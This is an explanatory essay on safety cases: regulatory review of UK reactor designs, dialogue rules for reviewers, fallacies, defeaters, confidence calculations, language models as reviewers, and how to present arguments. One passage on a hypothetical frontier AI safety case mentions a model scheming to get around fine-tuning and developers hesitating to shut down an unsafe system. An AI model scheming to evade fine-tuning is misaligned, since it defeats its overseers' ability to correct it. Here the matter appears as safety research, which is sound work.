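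It is less clear how strong the explanation has to be. Conlin and colleagues ask whether regulations should set a standard of proof, as the law does for courts, and suggest options including "beyond a reasonable doubt" and "on a balance of probabilities". ONR's summary mostly uses the word "adequate", often followed by "for the purposes of GDA", which leaves the standard to the inspectors' judgement.

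Conlin and colleagues also warn that after a new safety case regime has made companies think hard about safety, "the reflection can stagnate". Writing the first case takes a lot of effort, and they doubt that companies will repeat it every few years. They blame regulations that do not push for complete or strong arguments. They would require each company to include a plan for strengthening its argument, alongside the usual plan for reducing risk. All this is professional opinion, without measurements. Two of the three worked for an engineering consultancy, and they anticipate the objection that more argument would mean more work for consultants.

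### A weaker exchange at chemical sites

Their main example of a weaker regime is the one for major chemical sites under the 1999 regulations on the control of major accident hazards. Operators had to demonstrate some things, such as that they had identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures, but they only had to describe much of the rest.

The resulting reports were mostly descriptive. A typical one set out the company's safety management system without arguing that it suited the site's hazards. The risk assessment, which contained most of the argument, seldom addressed why the site used a dangerous process. An oil refinery's report, for instance, could analyse accidents with hydrofluoric acid without discussing the alternatives the company had rejected. Many companies also tried to present their site in a favourable light, but Conlin and colleagues thought the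 reports would have been more credible if they had stated their assumptions and limitations.

The reactor developer also began by describing its backup system, and ONR then asked it to justify the design. According to Conlin and colleagues, nuclear safety cases took a similar approach to those in other industries but differed in how rigorous and robust their arguments were. Their account is more than twenty years old, and it covers what operators wrote, not how many questions inspectors asked. The comparison is also a little unfair to the chemical inspectors, because new reactor designs are rare and few regulators could assign 40 specialists to every chemical site for two years.

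### Agreeing on the argument before the evidence exists

The successive reports on the UK HPR1000 are an example of phased submission. Kelly describes a three-stage version from a defence software standard. The developer writes a preliminary safety case after reviewing the requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before the system enters service.

A preliminary case sets out the main hazards, the standards that apply, the argument the developer plans to make, and the evidence it expects to collect. It contains almost no test results because there is nothing to test yet. In Kelly's example, the developer of a new car braking system plans to argue that it has dealt with every hazard, that the brakes comply with the standards, and that they are safer than existing ones. A regulator could object at this stage that "safer than existing ones" can't be assessed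 until the developer chooses a system to compare them with. Fixing this is quick at the preliminary stage, but after the tests it might mean running them all again.

Kelly recounts that engineers designed the Sellafield Alpha Reduction Plant more or less independently of its safety case. The safety department then found hazards so serious that nobody could write a convincing case for the design. An expensive redesign ran into new problems, because the engineers had again left the safety case until afterwards. They reached an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when they considered the safety case from the beginning.

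A late safety case also tends to be weaker. Its writers have to defend whatever design they receive, so they may have to argue that a failure is improbable when a different design would have ruled it out. The engineers may have forgotten why they made some of their choices.

Operators can continue to present safety cases in phases after construction. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, the operator presented safety cases before first loading fuel, before first generating power and before supplying the national grid.

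Early agreement can bias both the developer and the regulator. The SCSC guidance calls claims without evidence yet "aspirational" and warns that they can become self-fulfilling prophecies. A team that knows which results it needs may look only for those. The guidance therefore recommends a critical review, and assurance work broad enough to find evidence against the claims. An inspector who approved the plan may also find it awkward to reject the results, which is a good reason for someone else to take part in the final review.

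### Reopening the case

Under the same guidance, a case should change when the design, use or setting changes, and when people learn something new from operating the system. For the UK HPR1000, the developer froze the design in December 2019, and after that the regulators had a say in whether each modification entered the assessment. If an operator builds the reactor, it will take over the safety case and adapt it to the site. ONR then plans to examine what is new or different, without repeating the full assessment.

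Accidents elsewhere can also raise new questions about a design. The nuclear regulators of China, Britain, Argentina and South Africa formed a working group on the HPR1000, and in 2020 it published a common position on issues arising from the Fukushima accident. ONR used the group's work in its own assessment.

To reopen a case properly, an engineer has to know which parts of the argument a change affects. If a supplier replaces a sensor, for example, the engineer needs to find every claim that relied on the old one. Many companies cannot easily do this. For *The many faces of safety cases*, Stålhane and Myklebust (2023) interviewed people at 17 companies and organisations and found that only eight kept records linking the product to its safety case.

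### What practitioners complain about

Stålhane and Myklebust presented these interviews at ESREL 2023, a European conference on safety and reliability. They spoke to 35 experts in group video calls as part of a project on self-driving buses. Thirteen of the experts' organisations were Norwegian or Swedish, and the others came from Denmark, Turkey, Britain and the United States. The experts included more than 15 assessors, more than 15 safety case authors, risk experts and people from safety authorities.

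The paper gives its results by company, so it doesn't show whether assessors and safety case authors complained about different things. Comparing the two groups would be hard anyway, because about half of the experts had held more than one of the roles. None of the experts was a software developer or mechanical engineer doing practical work on a safety-critical system.

Ten of the 17 companies gave a reason for writing a safety case, and all ten said they needed to show they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. This reason is much closer to the old prescriptive approach than to the open argument that Cullen and Robens wanted. One company said a safety case proves nothing and only describes how the developers worked. But 13 companies valued safety cases for communicating within the company and with outsiders such as assessors and customers.

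Thirteen companies thought work on the safety case should start as early as possible, but only three developed it continuously alongside the product.

Stålhane and Myklebust report several other complaints without saying how many people made them. Engineers often see the safety case as bureaucracy that takes time away from "real engineering work". Some teams use it as a "garbage can" for anything that might worry someone. Requirements are scattered through long standards, so it is hard to be sure of having met them all. There are many ways to break a claim into smaller ones, and none of the interviewees knew how to choose between them.

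### Rolls-Royce's small reactor and the pressure for speed

Complaints about the burden of regulation have reached the British government too. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) called for "radical" reform and reported that many people in the nuclear sector were frustrated with the regulatory system. In response, ONR said in early 2026 that it would probably change its guidance on design assessments, but that the existing process would stay valid for projects already under way. In September, the regulators told ministers how they would speed up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

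The Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt reactor with many parts planned for factory construction, is the most advanced of the current projects. It is the first design to go through a "modernised" assessment with three steps instead of four. When the last step began in August 2024, the developer expected to finish in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Rolls-Royce SMR progresses to final step of UK assessment*. ONR has since given a completion date of December 2026, which would bring the whole assessment to 57 months.

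The questions are of the same kind as before. ONR told the developer that its submissions on fuel handling and storage contained some relevant information but that it needed to develop a "holistic safety demonstration". Another observation, on the safety case for dismantling the reactor, took more than fourteen months to resolve. ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-006* (2026) is dated 12 June 2026. A minister told Parliament in March that the completion date might still change, and ONR does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

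## How does an assessor test a safety argument?

ONR could require the developer of the UK HPR1000 to justify or change the reactor's backup system without first proving that the system was dangerous. Assessors in other industries also test safety arguments by asking questions that the developer must answer. Some researchers have written rules for these exchanges, and others have listed the mistakes an assessor should look for.

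### Three types of dialogue

In 1995, the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified conversations by what the participants know at the start and what they want to achieve. Three of their six types help to explain what happens in a review:

- In a persuasion dialogue, one person tries to get another to accept a statement that the other doesn't yet accept.
- In an information-seeking dialogue, one person asks for answers that the other presumably has.
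- In an inquiry dialogue, nobody knows the answer at the start, and the participants try to find it together.

The remaining types are negotiation, deliberation about what to do, and "eristic" dialogue, in which people mainly vent their grievances.

*Computer-assisted safety argument review* (Yuan, Kelly and colleagues, 2014) treats the review of a safety case mainly as persuasion. The developer tries to convince the reviewer that the argument is sound, and the reviewer may try to convince the developer that it has a weakness. But reviewers have to understand a system before they can criticise its safety argument, so they also spend a lot of time seeking information. That fits ONR's review of the UK HPR1000, in which most formal questions were requests for clarification. An inquiry begins when the reviewer asks something the developer doesn't know either, such as how the ventilator system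 would perform on patients unlike any in its records.

Confusing these types can waste a lot of time. If a reviewer only wants to know which patients the developer tested the system on, the developer should send a list rather than defend the test.

### The rules of a review

Yuan and colleagues propose a "dialectical model", a set of rules for a discussion in which a developer and a reviewer take turns. The developer first builds an argument from GSN elements such as claims, evidence, context and assumptions. The reviewer raises points about it, and the developer answers them and revises the argument. They repeat this until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument, or the developer withdraws it.

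| Reviewer's move | What the reviewer does | How the developer may reply |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks an open question, such as "what?" or "how?" | Add a claim, context or assumption |
| Question | Asks a yes-or-no question | Say yes or no, or withdraw the point |
| Challenge | Asks "why?" | Give a justification or a further claim, or withdraw |
| Counter-argument | Argues for the opposite conclusion | Defend the original claim or withdraw it |
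| Resolution demand | Points to two statements that seem to conflict | Withdraw one, or explain why both can stand |
| Comment | Makes any other remark | Add to the argument or comment in return |

In this model, the safety case is a "commitment store" that holds everything the developer has asserted and not withdrawn. Only the developer can change it. A separate log records every exchange, so a later reader can find out why a claim changed.

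The burden of proof falls on the developer, so a reviewer can challenge a claim without offering evidence against it. The developer has to answer every point before ending its turn, and every branch of the argument must still end in evidence.

These rules don't determine when an answer is good enough, so an unreasonable reviewer could keep asking "why?" forever. The parties can agree on a maximum number of rounds, but that only ends the discussion without settling whether the answers were good enough. The rules also let the reviewer challenge a claim, but only query, question or comment on an assumption. A developer could therefore protect a weak claim by calling it an assumption, and the reviewer would have to challenge the claims that rest on it.

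The model combines parts of earlier ones, because Yuan and colleagues studied five and found none suitable on its own. They faulted some of the five for having too few ways to ask for information, specialised vocabulary, or long or complicated rules. Most of the moves come from Mackenzie's DC, published in 1979, and a descendant, DE. Both allowed only yes-or-no questions, so Yuan and colleagues borrowed open questions from a model by Ravenscroft and Pilkington, which also gave the two participants different roles. The other two models they studied were Walton and Krabbe's model of persuasion and one by Prakken.

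Yuan and colleagues at the University of York built the new rules into a program and revised it twice. In the last evaluation, two safety engineers each spent about an hour creating and reviewing a safety case with it. Two usability experts also tried the program and rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average. One engineer liked having a history of the dialogue, and participants wanted the program to warn them when withdrawing one claim left another without support. A few people found the program easy to use, but the team did not measure whether it helped reviewers find more flaws.

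### Ten moves about the ventilator system

The table follows a fictional review of the ventilator system under these rules.

| | Move | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim (developer) | The system is acceptably safe for every adult patient in this unit. |
| 2 | Evidence (developer) | In a test on past records, the hospital's strict cut-off passed only 2 of every 100 unready patients. |
| 3 | Challenge (reviewer) | Why does a result on old records make the system safe at the bedside? |
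| 4 | Justification (developer) | A clinician examines every patient before extubation and will catch most of the few unready patients who pass. |
| 5 | Query (reviewer) | Which patients do the test records cover? |
| 6 | Context (developer) | They cover patients aged 18 to 80. |
| 7 | Resolution demand (reviewer) | The developer must reconcile "every adult patient" with records that stop at 80. |
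| 8 | Withdrawal (developer) | The developer withdraws the claim about every adult patient. |
| 9 | Claim (developer) | The system is acceptably safe for patients in this unit aged 18 to 80. |
| 10 | Context (developer) | The software makes no recommendation for anyone older. |

At move 3, the assessor challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. The developer has to supply what Toulmin called a warrant, and this warrant relies on clinicians, whom the developer had not mentioned before. A careful reviewer would next ask how often a tired clinician overrules the system.

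The reviewer only has to show that the developer claimed more than the evidence covered, not that the system is dangerous for older patients. Under the narrower claim, the unit gets no help with patients over eighty. If the unit wanted that help, the developer and the hospital would have to begin an inquiry, perhaps by running the system on older patients for a few months without showing anyone its advice.

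### Checking for fallacies

The GSN standard recommends that reviewers test a safety argument in four steps, which are based on Kelly's work and summarised in *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). First, the reviewer finds the claims, the evidence and the links between them. Second, they check the structure for problems such as circular arguments and unsupported claims. Third, they check that the argument is complete and clear enough to judge. Fourth, they assess whether the premises justify the conclusion, which takes the most expertise. Kelly warned that reviewers who have to dig the argument out of a badly organised document may comment mostly on its presentation.

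For the last step, a list of common mistakes can help. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) combines five general lists of fallacies and keeps 33 that seemed likely to occur in safety arguments. It sorts these into eight groups so that a reviewer doesn't have to memorise all 33. If an argument relies on statistics, for example, the reviewer looks at the mathematical group, which includes relying on samples that are too small or unrepresentative.

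Some of the examples come from real safety cases. One case was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The argument had four premises, presented as direct evidence that the training for flight crews was well designed. Three of them were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. These premises are irrelevant because a specification can exist and still be bad.

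The argument in another safety case was that all of European airspace would be safe because each region would be. It left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this "fallacious composition", which means inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do, without considering how the parts interact.

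A third fallacy, "arguing from ignorance", is easy to commit when listing hazards. A developer might claim to have found all the credible hazards because there is no evidence of any others. Whether this is a fallacy depends on how thoroughly the developer searched, because a thorough search that finds no others is a good reason to think the list is complete.

The two reviewers of the argument about vertical distance recorded 15 and 18 fallacies, but only four were the same. This was partly because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring mistake. But each also found two ambiguous passages that the other did not. An important safety case should therefore have more than one reviewer.

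The list also leaves out deliberate deception, because Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety arguments don't contain any, so it would do little to expose a developer who had hidden a failed test. The researchers planned controlled trials to find out whether using the list made reviewers more accurate.

### Searching for defeaters

Many problems with a safety argument come from facts that its author left out or didn't know. To find them, an assessor has to look for defeaters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. For the ventilator system, this could be news that early extubations rose at another hospital after it installed the system. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the discovery that someone mislabelled the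 test records. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the records might come from a hospital with much healthier patients.

The developer has to respond differently depending on which type an assessor has found. Correcting the labels would answer the second objection but not the third.

Barrett and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical safety case for an advanced AI system that someone might use for cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer would take the system offline within a day if it proved unsafe. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the warrant is that the test represented real conditions. The defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. Shutting down a commercial product is expensive, and a drill doesn't test whether executives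 would accept that cost.

They recommend searching for defeaters in stages. The people who wrote the safety case start by attacking it themselves. One technique is the "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for further defeaters. Outsiders do the same next, as the evaluation organisation METR has done with Anthropic's risk arguments. The writers revise the case after each stage. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system, where outside reviewers discovered a risk of launching a missile by accident. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

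It is less clear how much an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater strengthens a safety case or only restores the confidence people had before they thought of it. The point about arguing from ignorance suggests that the answer depends on how thorough the search was. There is reason to trust the argument more if capable people with access to the evidence tried hard to break it and failed, but not if the developer only answered a few weak objections that it chose itself.

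### Challenging the case while writing it

Assessors usually get involved late, when design changes are expensive. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends that developers challenge their own arguments from the start. The developer writes one level of the risk argument, lists the serious challenges to it, decides how to answer each one and makes the necessary changes before moving down to the next level. Independent reviewers examine the result, possibly several times, and the developer keeps the case up to date while the system is in use.

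Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the first version of the argument covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

| Challenge | How the developer answers it |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes. | A confidence argument about who wrote and checked the document |
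| Users may modify the pump. | A rebuttal: tests show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Users may not follow the guide. | An operational argument about training and audits |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete. | A confidence argument about how engineers compiled the list, and a system for reporting new hazards |
| The materials in earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not on the list. | A change: the developer adds the hazard and a new claim about it |

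Some of these answers are promises, because nobody can audit how people use the pump until they have it. The regulator will therefore decide before some of the evidence is available. The method at least makes these promises explicit, so somebody can check later whether the developer kept them.

An assessor could still object to the fourth answer. The developer argues that the list of hazards is complete because qualified people followed a rigorous process. But the same process missed allergic reactions, a hazard already known from earlier pumps. A good assessor would ask why, and what else it might have missed.

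Hawkins recommends keeping the answered challenges on record but out of the main diagram, so that readers can follow the argument and still see what the developer considered. Developers using this method are unlikely to think of challenges in their own blind spots, so the independent review is still necessary. Hawkins has shown only a simple example so far and plans to try the method on complex systems and with other developers.

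### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator might then reasonably ask how confident it should be in the conclusion. This confidence is separate from any probability in the claim itself. In the statement "we are 95% sure that the cut-off will pass no more than 2 in 100 unready patients", the 2 in 100 is part of the claim about the ventilator system, and the 95% is the level of confidence in that claim.

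Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate such a figure. Some use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which can keep belief, disbelief and uncertainty separate. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these techniques for cases where they gave implausible answers, and found such cases for nine. The inventors of two others had published no worked example that could be reproduced, and the example for the remaining technique was a poor basis for a test. Where possible, Graydon and Holloway adapted the inventors' own examples to avoid accusations of choosing unfair settings.

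One test used an argument covering 21 hazards. With good evidence throughout, a technique based on Dempster–Shafer theory gave the top claim a score of 0.80. Changing the evidence for one hazard so that it counted heavily against safety lowered the score only to 0.77. The good evidence about the other hazards had hidden a problem that any engineer would investigate.

They next merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped from 0.77 to 0.08. The analyst largely decides how finely to divide hazards, so a developer could have raised its score by splitting them.

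A technique based on Bayesian networks failed in a different way. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a few bad answers don't prove that a technique is usually wrong, but they put the burden of proof on the inventors. Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical evidence. The evidence for one was an experiment with 31 master's students, and for the other it was a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate.

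Barrett and colleagues use a simpler calculation from Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. People check the logic of the argument before they assign any numbers. Barrett and colleagues apply the calculation to a claim that the developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim depends on three sub-claims, a warrant for each, and a warrant for combining them, which makes seven components. If these are independent and have probabilities p₁ to p₇, the confidence in the claim is their product:

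p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

A more cautious formula adds up the doubts and subtracts them from one:

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

If each component has a probability of 95%, the first formula gives 70% and the second gives 65%. To reach 95% for the whole claim, each component needs about 99.3% under either formula. This is only a small part of a safety case, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for predictions about how people will behave.

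The result of these formulas can never be higher than the lowest probability, so strong components can't mask a weak one. But the result still depends on how the analyst divides the argument. An analyst who gives 95% to a single claim, and would also give 95% to each of the 19 smaller claims that make it up, gets 38% by using the smaller ones. The analyst's judgements are inconsistent, but this kind of inconsistency is common. The totals are also low partly because every component of the argument has to hold. A developer with two independent arguments for the same claim could be more confident, because one could still hold if the other failed.

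The calculation also requires starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried to get these from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Each copy played an expert, such as an economist or a policy analyst, and could revise its estimate after seeing the others' answers. This adapts the Delphi method, which normally uses human experts. On 100 forecasting questions, the combined estimates were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning that the stated probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Calibration alone is a limited test, because a forecaster who gives every question the same probability can be perfectly calibrated if that is how often the answer is yes.

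The copies then estimated how likely various defeaters were to hold. They assigned a probability of 67% to the claim that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% to the claim that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar estimates, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

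Barrett and colleagues still recommend this kind of assessment, because working out the numbers can improve a safety case even if the total isn't credible. Rough estimates can also help a developer decide which defeaters to investigate first. That use is easier to defend than a rule that a system may go ahead once the total reaches 95%.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long safety case in minutes, and it might also be able to find the flaws. Yu and colleagues had four models review three safety cases and one security case, using the four steps from the GSN standard. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now well out of date. The models produced 960 reviews across different prompts and repeated runs. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

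The reviews were more informative than useful. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 for informativeness when it had detailed instructions and an example (lower scores are better). Its averages for usefulness ranged from 1.9 to 3.0. The reviews often flagged supporting documents as missing when the models had not been given them, which did not help engineers who had those documents.

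Yu and colleagues couldn't calculate an overall error rate because they had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't tell how many the models missed or invented. They did know about some structural mistakes, such as two different claims with the same label. The models consistently found at least half of these duplicates but not all, and they sometimes missed every unfinished claim. In the safety case for a drug pump, two claims shared the label G3 and only one lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked it.

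The four models also differed in their ratings of the cases' quality. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. But the average ratings were all fairly close together, and kappa can then be low even when reviewers give similar scores. The result is a good reason not to rely on a single model's rating, but it doesn't show that the models found different flaws.

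Other researchers use language models only to suggest defeaters, and people judge them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls this approach promising but notes that it has limited coverage and still relies on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to sort through the suggestions, using 171 AI-generated defeaters from safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. One defeater is that the safety argument for the collider relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses.

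Human reviewers scored each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. These scores could help an engineer discard vague objections, but a specific and reasonable objection can still be wrong, for example if the collider has a second monitoring system that the model didn't know about. To measure error rates, researchers could plant known flaws in otherwise sound safety cases and count how many each model finds and how many false alarms it raises. They could give the same cases to human assessors for comparison.

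## How should the argument be put so that each reader can follow it?

People can question a safety argument only if they understand it, and an inspector, a clinician and a patient will each need a different explanation. For this, Kaas and Habli draw on Grice, who studied how people convey more in conversation than their words literally mean. Suppose a clinician asks whether anyone has tested the ventilator system on teenagers, and the developer replies, "It did very well on adults." The clinician will infer that nobody has, although the developer didn't say so.

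Grice thought listeners can do this because they assume the speaker is cooperating. His Cooperative Principle is that speakers should contribute what the conversation needs at that point, given its accepted purpose. He spelled out the principle in four groups of maxims.

| Maxims | What they ask of a speaker | How a developer could break them |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the listener needs, but no more. | Answering a question about one alarm with the whole test record |
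| Quality | Don't say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. | Promising accuracy for patients over eighty when nobody has tested any |
| Relation | Be relevant. | Answering a question about premature extubations by praising the system's speed |
| Manner | Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly. | Quoting an AUC-ROC of 0.94 to a patient's family |

Kaas and Habli use the maxims to plan a conversation about safety and to judge its "calibre" afterwards. They consider relevance the most important, and what is relevant depends on the listener's background. An answer that satisfies most patients might frustrate one who works with neural networks.

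### Four answers about the ventilator system

Kaas and Habli illustrate this with a few short imagined exchanges. In the first, a clinician asks the developer which features of a patient the system uses. The developer says it mainly uses those a clinician would expect, such as the level of sedation and the mode of ventilation. Kaas and Habli think this is enough, and that further detail could make the answer less relevant. For example, they would leave out that the developer worked out which features matter by averaging over the whole training dataset, so a particular recommendation may depend on different ones.

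That detail seems worth including, because a clinician deciding about one patient could easily take sedation and ventilation mode to be the reasons for that patient's result. The answer is relevant and clear, but it gives too little information.

Another detail they consider adding is that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity. In a later exchange, though, the developer says the system uses all three. The contradiction is probably an oversight in the paper, but it shows how easily a detail added to reassure the clinician could break the maxim of quality without the clinician noticing.

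In the second exchange, a patient or their representative asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will correctly predict when the patient is ready. The clinician replies that these procedures always carry risks, but that the system only assists and its predictions agree with the clinician's own judgement. The clinician is confident that the system will be right about this patient. Kaas and Habli find this answer sufficient for someone without a medical or technical background.

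It is certainly relevant, brief and easy to understand, but it claims more than the evidence allows. Tests on other patients show how often the system is right, not that it will be right this time. With the strict cut-off described earlier, the system would fail to recognise 44 of every 100 patients who were ready. Agreement with the clinician is also different from accuracy, because both could be wrong. Kaas and Habli's own paper opens with an exhausted doctor whose diagnostic system disagrees with her about a possible heart attack, so even the agreement isn't guaranteed. A more careful clinician could say:

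> It is sometimes wrong. We have set it to be cautious, so it is more likely to recommend leaving the tube in too long than taking it out too early. Whatever it recommends, I will examine you myself before I take the tube out.

This is no harder to follow, and it tells the patient what will protect them if the system makes a mistake.

In the third exchange, a regulator asks why ethnicity, gender and age are inputs, and whether they will bias the predictions. The developer explains that these features were in the training data and the team simply left them in. In its analysis, their importance is near zero, so they probably have a negligible effect.

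The developer's answer is clear and relevant. It gives a reason to think that three inputs matter little, but it doesn't establish that the predictions are fair. If a group makes up 1% of patients, even a large effect on that group will barely change an average. The system could also treat groups differently because of other features correlated with ethnicity or age. To assess fairness, the regulator would need the error rates for each group.

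The regulator then asks whether any evidence shows that a system without these inputs performs differently. The developer admits it has not trained one, but says it has reason to believe that leaving them out would not reduce the risk of bias. Kaas and Habli praise the honesty of this answer. They think giving the reasons would add too much, since the regulator can ask for them.

The admission meets the maxim of quality very well. But the regulator can't tell whether the developer has adequate evidence for the second half of the answer without hearing the reason, which the developer could have given in one more sentence. Kaas and Habli themselves explain that protected characteristics can be implicit in other features, so removing them from the inputs may achieve little.

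### When the speaker wants approval

Grice wrote his maxims as if the purpose of conversation were to exchange information as effectively as possible. Kaas and Habli instead take the purpose of a safety conversation to be persuading the listener to believe a justified claim that they assume is true. They call an exchange high-calibre if it is "maximally efficient" at this from the listener's point of view.

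A developer and a regulator only partly share a purpose. The developer wants approval, while the regulator wants to find out whether to give it. A regulator who assumes the developer is cooperating will be easy to mislead, because cooperative listeners fill in gaps in the speaker's favor. A hurried regulator might accept "It did very well on adults" as a complete answer.

Kaas and Habli's measure also assumes that the claim is true, so an assessor could use it only by already knowing which systems are safe. If two developers give identical answers with equal sincerity, but one of their systems has a dangerous fault that nobody has found, only the other developer is passing on a true belief, and the assessor can't tell which one that is. The measure also rewards efficiency, which is strange because a good challenge from the assessor slows the persuasion down. Holloway (2008), in *Safety Case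 Notations*, asks whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of a true claim or to convince them of a false one. The measure doesn't address the second mistake, which can kill people when the system is safety-critical.

There is a good reply to this. Under the maxim of quality, speakers must not assert anything without adequate evidence, and an assessor can check whether a developer has that evidence without knowing whether the system is safe. Grice's shared purpose can also be minimal, since he requires only "a mutually accepted direction". Two parties who hope for different outcomes can still agree to examine the same argument, and a developer has a strong reason to cooperate if the regulator can refuse permission. This also fits Kaas and Habli's view that people ought to question safety claims. On this reading, a good exchange leaves the listener as confident as the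 evidence warrants, which may be less confident than before.

The maxim of quantity still needs amending. The developer knows about problems that the assessor wouldn't think to ask about, and could use "no more than required" as an excuse for leaving out a failed test. A rule like the Ministry of Defence's on counter-evidence would help, because evidence against a claim would then always count as required information.

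All of this is advice from first principles. Kaas and Habli did not try the maxims on real clinicians, patients or regulators.

### The same argument as a diagram and as prose

The form of a safety argument also affects who can follow it. Engineers developed diagrams because free text made it hard to ensure that everyone understood a complicated argument in the same way, according to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019). But Holloway, a NASA researcher, is one of the people who find words easier than diagrams. He took a small GSN argument about a control system and rewrote it in five text formats. The part about hazards has roughly this structure in GSN:

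- Goal: the developer has eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard.
  - Context: the list of hazards from the hazard analysis, and the limits on tolerable risk.
  - Strategy: take each hazard in turn.
    - Sub-goal: hazard 1 cannot occur. Solution: formal verification.
    - Sub-goal: hazard 2 has a probability below one in a million per year. Solution: fault tree analysis.
    - Sub-goal: hazard 3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year. Solution: fault tree analysis.

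Formal verification is a mathematical proof about the design, and a fault tree analysis works out which combinations of failures could cause a hazard and how likely they are. In ordinary prose, the same argument might read:

> Our analysis found three hazards. We proved mathematically that the first cannot occur. The second would be catastrophic, so we allow it a chance of at most one in a million each year, and our fault tree analysis puts it below that. The third would be serious but not catastrophic, so we allow it a chance of at most one in a thousand each year, and fault tree analysis puts it below that too. We have therefore eliminated or sufficiently reduced every hazard we found.

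The diagram lets a reader quickly check that every claim is ultimately supported by evidence. The prose makes it easier to see why the second hazard has a stricter limit than the third. In GSN, that reason would go in a separate "justification" box, which a reader has to know how to interpret.

Both prose and diagrams can hide mistakes. In his own prose version, Holloway writes that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where he must have meant "eliminated", and the error is easy to miss. In diagrams, the word "context" causes a less obvious problem. One reader might take the context in the example as a pointer to the list of hazards, and another as an assurance that the list is right. Graydon, in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, warns that the definitions of this GSN element allow several interpretations, so readers may have misplaced confidence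 in the system.

Holloway's other formats are more regimented. In structured prose, the writer keeps full sentences but labels the claims, evidence and other parts. The remaining three are a numbered outline, a two-column layout like a school geometry proof, and nested brackets like those in the programming language LISP. A writer can turn structured prose into a GSN diagram, as *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) notes, so a developer doesn't have to use the same form for every reader.

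*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) developed two of these ideas further. Its "monograph" begins with the main conclusion and an outline of the claims beneath it. It then argues for each claim in full sentences, working from the bottom up so that readers see the support for a claim before they have to accept it. A glossary follows. The alternative is a table with a label, a conclusion and a short argument in each row.

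They recommend the monograph for readers who are new to the field and suggest that the table may suit experts better. They base this on psychological research in which novices learned more from fully explicit texts, while knowledgeable readers benefited from filling in some steps themselves. But that research was about learning, and an expert assessor who fills in a missing step may be supplying reasoning that the developer never had.

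Heavner and Holloway also advise writers to state each assumption only once, at the highest level where it applies, because repetition may make readers overconfident in the system. But a specialist who reads only one branch could then miss an assumption stated at the top.

Shortening a claim can change its meaning. In Heavner and Holloway's example, the conclusion of the full argument is that the developer has eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. The claim in the outline at the front is that all identified hazards "have been eliminated", which is true of just one of the three hazards.

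### What readers understand

Practitioners like diagrams, with some reservations. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people, including two software developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. Seven said the clear structure of a safety case helps developers and assessors communicate. One of the assessors said it also made problems easier to pinpoint, so manufacturers could see what the regulator was looking for.

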